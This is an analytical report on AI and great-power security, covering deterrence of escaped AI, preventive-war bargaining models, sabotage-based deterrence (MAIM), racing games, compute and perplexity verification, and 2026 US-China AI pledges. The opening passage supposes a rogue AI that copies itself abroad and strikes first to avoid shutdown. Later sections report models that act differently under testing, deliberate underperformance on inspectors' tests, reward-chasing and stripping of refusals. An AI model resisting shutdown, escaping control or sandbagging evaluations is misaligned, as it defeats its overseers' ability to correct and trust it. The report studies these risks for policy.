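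An AI with copies in many countries would also be hard to retaliate against, because it would have no capital city to threaten. In the deterrence formula, both the chance of retaliation and the damage it would do could therefore be small. If the AI expected its operators to shut it down, the status quo might also be worth little to it, and it would have little to lose by acting first. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma, in which humans and AI might both prefer to cooperate but each fear that the other will strike.

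Punishment could still work on an AI that depended on a few large data centres, as long as it valued its survival or needed to survive to reach its goals. A government could also try to make the status quo more attractive to the AI, for example by offering to preserve it instead of deleting it, but neither side would have much reason to believe the other's promises.

The remaining option is denial, which does not depend on the AI's goals. Keeping weapons off networks, repairing software and guarding large data centres would all help. Generous and colleagues also recommend studying rogue AI on an isolated computer, keeping defensive plans out of the data used to train AI, and preparing teams and equipment in advance. They accept that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term.

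A country under attack from an escaped American AI might not believe that the United States had lost control of it, since a government that had ordered the attack would also claim to have lost control. The country might then retaliate against American cities, which would punish people who had not chosen the attack and do nothing to stop the AI.

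## How rivals respond to a growing lead

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can build more nuclear missiles, speed up its own AI work, or try to steal or damage the rival's. A preventive attack is sabotage or force that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The fear behind such an attack may be mistaken. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival could mistake a company's progress for a government's. For example, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

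### When waiting is worse than war

In the bargaining model, talks can fail because one side has a secret. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that they can also fail without secrets on either side if the balance of power is about to shift.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100 in each of six periods. Each loses 10 if they go to war, and the winner keeps the prize for all remaining periods. The state falling behind in AI still has a 50 percent chance of winning. If it fights now, it can expect half of 600, minus 10, which is 290.

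Suppose the state's chance of winning will drop to 10 percent after the first period. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, 100. After that, the leader only has to offer it what it could expect from a war, which is 10 percent of 500, minus 10, or 40. Peace is therefore worth at most 140, and the state does better by attacking. If its chance drops only to 45 percent, peace is worth up to 315 and the two can reach a deal.

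| Chance of winning after the first period | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 290 | 140 |
| 40 percent | 290 | 290 |
| 45 percent | 290 | 315 |

The leader also wants to avoid war and could promise to be generous later, but once it is far ahead it will have no reason to keep that promise. To avoid war through an immediate concession in the 10 percent case, it would have to hand over 250 in the first period, when only 100 is available.

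The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If a rival's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 percent in five equal steps, attacking is never worthwhile, because at each step the leader can compensate the rival for the next one. To do this, the leader has to give up 90 of the 100 in the first period.

Pruet and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AI. In their scenario, the leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity, and the follower can attack the leader's AI or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the follower would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If they arrive abruptly, the follower may expect more harm from waiting than from a war. The leader wants to keep its lead in both cases, because AI is useful even to a country with no enemies.

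The "spiky" progress of late 2026 ought to be fairly reassuring to rivals, since it is still gradual overall. However, Pruet and colleagues note that AI models have tended to improve at many things at once, so a rival that sees a sudden jump in hacking ability may fear similar jumps in other capabilities.

The follower may attack without being sure that its chance of winning will fall. In the example, if it thinks that chance will either fall to 10 percent or stay at 50, it will attack when it puts the probability of the fall above 25 percent. Rendall and colleagues add that governments could easily misjudge the balance, because AI cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles. A secret cyberattack might also have weakened one side without its knowledge, so both could enter a war expecting to win.

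Nuclear weapons, however, reduce the incentive to attack. If each side's losses from war exceeded 200, a third of the whole prize, an attacker would be worse off even in the 10 percent case, and losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that. A government would have reason to attack only if it regarded falling behind as almost as bad as nuclear war. Patell and Guest think it might, if it believed that its country's survival was at stake. They report that analysts disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

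### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would know this, none would try.

Rivals would begin with espionage, to learn how far the leading project had got. They could then sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider or a hacker corrupt a training run to make the model worse. If that failed, they could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step would be to bomb the data centre, and after that they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

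Sabotage is attractive because it harms the follower less than war does. In the example where the follower's chance drops to 10 percent, suppose sabotage has an 80 percent chance of preventing the drop. It is then worth up to 300 before subtracting the follower's losses from it, compared with 290 from fighting. In practice it would probably only delay the drop, so the follower would have to keep sabotaging the leader.

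For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work, each side has to see roughly what the other is doing, be able to disrupt it, and know which projects would provoke an attack. Both also have to keep an attack from growing into a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest that governments agree on what each step of escalation would mean, and that companies build data centres far from cities.

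Critics doubt that anyone could say when to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no obvious threshold. Supporters can reply that vague red lines have deterred nuclear powers for decades, and that states could choose a line such as fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider a likely route to sudden dominance. But that line has become harder to draw since they wrote. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and no one has explained what percentage should trigger an attack.

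A rival's progress in AI is also hard to observe. Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, doubts that intelligence about it would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Leaks and satellite photographs may be enough for a government deciding whether to corrupt a training run, since it would lose little by being wrong, but it would want much stronger evidence before bombing another nuclear power.

Mazarr also objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. But an attack on AI, unlike a counterforce strike on nuclear forces, could succeed without destroying nearly every target. Destroying 90 percent of a country's AI chips would cripple a large training run. Spreading the chips over many sites also slows training, because the sites have to exchange data constantly.

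Destroying chips would not erase the victim's knowledge, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM does not stop progress in algorithms, which might let the victim rebuild its project with fewer chips. An attack could also lead the victim to work in secret, as Iraq did when it pursued nuclear weapons after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

Better AI could undermine MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deterrence might prevent a race, but they expect leading projects to fix flaws in their software with large numbers of AIs and catch saboteurs with better surveillance. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably block the attack. Its rivals would therefore have to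 strike early, when they had the least evidence that a strike was necessary.

Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on a first strike working. This might matter little if both sides had good intelligence and a clear line for what would trigger an attack, since each would know how to avoid one. Otherwise, both would watch each other for signs of a breakthrough and might attack because of a false alarm.

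### Talk of bombing data centres

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, published a report for CNAS in August 2026. Several headlines in September made it sound more hawkish than it is, with the claim that he wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres.

Stokes discusses what a "laggard state" could do if its rival had AGI or were about to get it. As quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he says it could sabotage the rival's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, also quotes him saying that conventional munitions can destroy a data centre.

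The formal recommendations are milder. Stokes advises the US government to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also wants diplomatic channels with China on AI. The United States is currently ahead, so he has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough. But any state that is behind, as China is now, would have the same options.

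At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned the science of nuclear weapons and then worked out what it meant for policy. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted part of this remark as an admission that he had sought to influence policy from the start.

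The Global Times editorial called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said such ideas could enter official US policy. Global Times is usually more strident than Chinese diplomats, so the editorial is weak evidence of what China's leaders think. But it shows that a think tank's contingency planning can look like a threat to people in other countries. American critics also objected. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, said it would be extremely reckless to strike data centres because of what they might do in future.

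In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and TechRadar reports that the strikes knocked some US military systems offline. The strikes show that attacks on data centres can work, but Iran was already at war and neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons.

A closer precedent is American policy towards China in 1963 and 1964. US officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, but it could today, so a president would need a much better reason to attack than Johnson had.

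Rivals might have a motive to act against the leader if they believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a huge advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. Their support for action against China's AI depended on how large an advantage they expected the first mover to gain. Rivals also have less violent options. Besides cyberattacks and strikes, Pimpale lists disrupting the leader's supply chain and its access to skilled people.

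For now, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers the way it does those in Silicon Valley.

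### Why both sides may race anyway

The follower's most obvious response is to speed up. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two equal countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. They choose at the same time, and one of them is certain to build AGI. Racing is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, if

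(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A is the value of getting AGI first, and B is the value of AGI to the country that comes second. If only one country races, the other still has a chance x, less than one half, of getting there first. The last variable, c, is the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict that both suffer if either races.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by racing against a rival that holds back. If the rival is already racing, a country always does better by racing too, because the harm will occur anyway.

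Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, which makes the left-hand side 16. The table shows what each country can expect when the shared harm is below 16 and when it is above 16.

| What the countries do | Shared harm of 10 | Shared harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one races | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other | 46 for the racer, 14 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

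When the harm is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each prefers to race, and they end up with 50 each although they could have had 60. When the harm is 30, a country does best by holding back as long as its rival does the same, so each has to trust the other to hold back. Both also have to agree that the harm is that large.

Countries can also change their minds as the race goes on. Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive at random, with a chance p in each round that it does not arrive. Until it does, each country earns C per round if both hold back, and a country that races alone earns F. If they keep to one pace throughout, restraint can last when

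((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With a shared harm of 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, holding back must earn at least 0.67 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer. A slower pace also seems unlikely to earn more at all, because customers pay for the newest models.

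Each country could develop AI carefully until the other races, then race permanently. This threat can keep both from racing if they value the future enough and gain more per round from careful development than from racing each other. It only works if they can detect cheating, and it fails if they know in advance which round will be the last.

The model has no option to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow their economies most by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what its rival does.

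Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each country's AI project is worth 10 to it, or 4 if the other side sabotages it. Carrying out sabotage lowers a country's own total by 1, and each country counts half the value of its rival's project as a loss to itself. If neither sabotages, each ends up with 5. A country that sabotages alone gets 7 and its victim gets −1, so both sabotage, and each ends up with 1.

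Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first all make the rivalry less stable. New weapons make coming second worse, which in Abraham and colleagues' model means a larger gap between A and B. The two RAND papers differ on repeated play. Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation, perhaps because a country that races in one round of their model gains no lasting head start. If every success made the next one easier, a country would have more to lose by waiting. Both papers conclude that fear of a shared catastrophe could lead the two countries to cooperate, in Root's case by keeping the technology from spreading.

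### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, think the United States should prepare to survive the race to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win it or slow anyone down. In April 2026 they proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, based on an idea from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as quickly as those weapons changed.

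In the worked example, a state has reason to attack if it expects its chance of winning to drop to 10 percent, but does better to wait if it can keep that chance above 40 percent. Good defences could keep it that high even if the rival's AI were still far ahead, and so might prevent a war. They would also give a government time to find out whether a rival's reported breakthrough was real.

Mazarr's similar proposal is more specific about what to build. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, harden the rest, keep spare capacity, and defend all of it against hackers and missiles. It would also keep investing in AI and promise not to attack China's AI projects, ideally in return for the same promise. A 2026 RAND paper on resilience extends the work to companies, infrastructure operators and local governments, and compares it to civil defence and to American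 preparations against terrorism after 2001.

Rideout advises making data centres as hard to destroy as possible, whereas MAIM needs them to stay vulnerable so that no state can race ahead in safety. If only the United States protected its data centres, China might feel less secure, because it could no longer sabotage them quietly and would have only missiles left. Resilience is therefore most stabilising if both countries have it and it extends to their power grids, armed forces and nuclear deterrents.

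This response also works better against a gradual lead than an abrupt one. Well-protected data centres would not save a country if its rival fielded new weapons faster than the country could counter them. Mazarr acknowledges this limit, as he expects superintelligence to arrive slowly and unevenly.

A leader can also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A rival would fear the worst only if it believed that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States will use it to destroy the rival's independence. In their worked example, the rival thinks the first two are each 60 percent likely and treats the third as certain, so it sees a 36 percent chance of disaster, which is enough to justify an attack. If American restraint lowered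 the rival's estimate of the third to 60 percent, the overall chance would fall to 22 percent, and waiting would be the better choice.

Promises alone might not achieve this. Patell and Guest point out that a government planning to exploit a decisive advantage could behave well until it had one, and the gains could far outweigh any damage to its reputation. Elections can also replace a restrained president with an aggressive one. They therefore consider measures that would make abuse difficult or impossible, such as building respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI models. Some of their ideas depend on technology that does not yet exist.

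Restraint by the leading country would mainly serve its own interests, because even a war it won could do it enormous harm. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

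## What can be verified, and what agreements would need

A promise of restraint from the leading state is unlikely to reassure a rival that cannot check it. Agreements between rivals therefore usually need verification, which means checking what a state is doing with AI by methods its rival can trust.

### Computing, training, capability and use

A rival might want to check how much computing power a state has, what it is training, how capable the resulting model is, and how the state uses that model. Computing power is the easiest of these to check, and how the state uses the model is the hardest.

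| What a rival wants to know | What it can see from outside | What needs inspectors or special hardware | What nobody can check yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing | Large data centres, chip sales | The exact number and type of chips | That no hidden site exists |
| What it is training | Very little | Records of how the chips are used | Whether "product" work is really research |
| How capable the model is | Test scores of public models | Tests of unreleased models | Whether the state has shown its best model |
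| What it uses the model for | Some effects, after the event | Records of use, limits built into chips | What copies on closed networks are doing |

Outside estimates of computing power are useful but rough. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the working supply at the end of 2025. If the working supply were the full 20 million, the difference between 10 and 15 percent would be a million chips.

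To find out what the chips are being used to train, inspectors would need access to records and a definition of what they were looking for. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for limits on the computing that companies use to improve AI. Companies would have an incentive to relabel research as product development or safety work, so the definition is broad enough to count some harmless work as research rather than miss real research. It excludes work that needs little computing, which makes inspection manageable, but a small experiment that halved the computing needed for training would be worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

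How a model is used is hardest to check because a model is a file that can be copied and altered. An inspector could confirm that a particular copy had not changed since the last visit, but could not rule out other copies. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights can, for little money, undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A state could therefore show inspectors a model that refuses to design weapons and run an altered copy elsewhere.

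### Why counting chips is becoming less useful

Many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring computing power because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones. They assume that training a dangerous model takes so much computing power that inspectors could watch every site able to do it.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason to doubt this. He said Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures.

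An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 32,000 chips, or 0.16 percent of the world's supply, could do 10²⁶ operations in three months. The estimate for OpenAI is uncertain by a million chips, which could do the same number of operations in three days.

The computing needed to reach a given capability also falls over time as software improves, as Epoch AI's work on its capabilities index shows. Suppose, for illustration, that this amount falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, about 3,600 chips could do in three months what had taken 32,000. An agreement that limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations would then allow far more capable models than its negotiators had in mind.

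Regulators have the same problem. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have to look for groups of about 3,200 chips, which many more sites have.

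*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous post, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing. One reply noted that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, a rival would not need to match the largest model to have a dangerous one.

Counting chips is still a good way to estimate how much AI work a state can do, since every copy of a model needs chips to run. A state with 3,600 chips might train a capable model in secret, but it could not run millions of automated engineers.

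### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a short piece of text. Log-perplexity measures how well it predicts:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on the company's own code. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model that scored 0.76.

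Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a limit on computing, a score limit would also cover better software, which lowers the score even if the developer uses no more chips.

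However, perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but objected to using perplexity alone as a limit. He compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

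| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that the measure sets a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he also expects developers to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards instead of doing what its developers intended.

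OpenAI concedes several of these weaknesses. It adds that developers test on different texts and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. As models approach that score, small improvements in perplexity would correspond to larger gains in ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi considers the measure highly useful despite similar objections, but notes that models get different scores if they divide text into tokens differently.

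Kaplan would combine a test of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors based at the companies. This would be harder to game, but it would require much more access than two rival governments are likely to give each other.

Tests of finished models are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress, nearly twice the average American lead over China. METR has since added harder tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still find that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

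Models may also notice that someone is testing them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. A state could also train a model to do badly on inspectors' tests. Inspectors therefore can't conclude from a bad result that a model lacks an ability, although a good result proves that it has one.

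### How a leader might show restraint

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest compare signals of restraint that have different kinds of drawbacks for the state sending them.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and a rival's preventive attack would be a loss of 30 for either. The table shows what each kind of signal would achieve.

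| Signal | What an aggressive government would do | Does it protect the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 20 now, for example by scrapping weapons | Pay 20, wait, then take 100 | No |
| Make a public promise that costs 20 to break | Promise, then break it and keep 80 | No |
| Deposit 120 that it loses if it attacks | Keep the peace, since attacking would lose it 20 | Yes |

Patell and Guest consider deposits like this, which a third party would hold in escrow, among the more promising signals. The deposit would have to be enormous, though. If AI made dominance worth 1,000, a deposit of 120 would no longer be enough. The United States would also need a reason not to attack once it got the deposit back.

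Their most practical suggestion is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. An aggressive United States would have to overpower both the rival and the host at once. But the host would have to be willing to act, and a country that relied on American troops for its defence might not dare to.

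More ambitious guarantees would make abuse impossible. The United States might build AI that could not design disarming weapons, or that refused to, even if the president asked. If rivals were certain of this, they would have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest see several obstacles:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably.
- Rivals would have to confirm that the known models are safe and that no secret ones exist.
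- AI that only does ordinary science could still produce discoveries with military uses.
- A safe model might help to build a successor without the same limits.

They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. To reassure a rival, these weapons would have to make up much of the American arsenal, and neither side could have a way to falsify their detection of an attack. A missile that switches itself off over a particular country is more realistic, because it only has to detect its own location.

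The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set a precedent for automatic punishment. Any party could report a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China disputed their legality. Such a mechanism seems much less likely to work against a state far more powerful than all others.

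The United States could take modest steps now, such as building respect for sovereignty into its AI models, telling more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The details would matter, because a 2014 war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a quick attack by autonomous weapons.

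Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might reassure a rival that is unsure whether the United States could or would dominate it. A rival that was certain the United States could and would do so would be very hard to reassure.

### Inspection against secrecy

Inspectors need to see how a developer works, but a rival could use the same information to catch up. METR's study of Anthropic showed how difficult it is to allow inspection while protecting that information, even between organisations on good terms. A German version of METR's summary, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says METR's staff had extensive access from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training and computing, test results for internal models and forecasts for future ones. But because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to rely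 on METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal.

The United States and China would find it hard to agree on an inspector they both trusted. If the inspector sent Beijing only a verdict, China would have to rely on it for its security without seeing the evidence. Sending the evidence might also reveal methods for training a better model. A list of data centres would help to verify an agreement, but it would also help a state sabotage those data centres.

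Special hardware might ease this problem. A chip could report how many operations it had done, or block connections to a group of chips above a certain size, without revealing the model it was running. One such system might need several years of development, according to its designers. Both sides would also have to trust the chips, which is difficult when one side designs most of them. Millions of existing chips would lack the special hardware.

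### A missile treaty and a germ-weapons treaty

Arms control has worked best with objects that inspectors can count. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection.

The treaty also protected design secrets during inspections. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned missile. American inspectors lived nearby and checked what left the factory, using an X-ray machine that showed enough of a missile to identify it without revealing the whole design. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

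The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection plan, partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

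The missile treaty is a good precedent for limiting the number of chips because inspectors can count chips, as they can missiles, and a few factories make them. It is a poor precedent for limiting what people do with chips, because models and research are more like germs, in that the same laboratory can do peaceful or military work and a small sample can be copied without limit.

### Why the leader may not sign

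An agreement to stop at a certain level of capability affects the leader first. If the United States and China both had to wait there until safety research reached a milestone, China would catch up completely whenever the research took longer than the American lead.

Qian quotes a similar argument from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. But no lead may ever seem large enough. President Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). "SI", or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Someone who believes Trump's claim has little reason to trade away any part of a lead.

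The leader may also think it can slow down without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too, so the United States would lose less of its lead by being cautious. But slowing down without a treaty would not commit China to being careful, or prove to China that American companies had slowed down.

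The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that a country will sometimes sign an agreement that requires it to give up more weapons than the other side. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846. In return, the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. A country leading in AI would similarly need something in return, such as less risk of a preventive attack or of a disaster that would harm both countries. It might also sign if it expected to lose its lead anyway.

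### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to any inspections. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' written accounts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Each account describes the incident channel in one sentence, without defining an incident or specifying what the two sides must tell each other.

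Such a channel can be useful without verification. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1967 the United States used it to explain why its aircraft were flying towards an American ship that Israel had attacked. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, a quick warning might similarly prevent retaliation. But a channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

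The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". No written statement released after the talks contains the military pledge. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September.

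By contrast, the White House's and China's accounts both include an earlier, narrower pledge, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check that the other is keeping the pledge, but neither has an obvious reason to break it, because a leader who let a machine start a nuclear war would be risking their own country.

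Ordinary weapons are different, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Bessent also gave two versions of the pledge. In one, humans take part in "any" military decision, while in the other they only have to be involved before a "major" operation begins. Under the second, a general could order an attack and leave the choice of every target to AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

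Even the stricter version would be hard to verify. From outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that a machine chose. An officer who approved 600 targets in an eight-hour shift would have 48 seconds for each, which might satisfy the wording without giving a human much control. To know more, China and the United States would each need to see the software and records of the other's weapons systems. Both militaries guard these closely because they would also show an enemy how to defeat the weapons.
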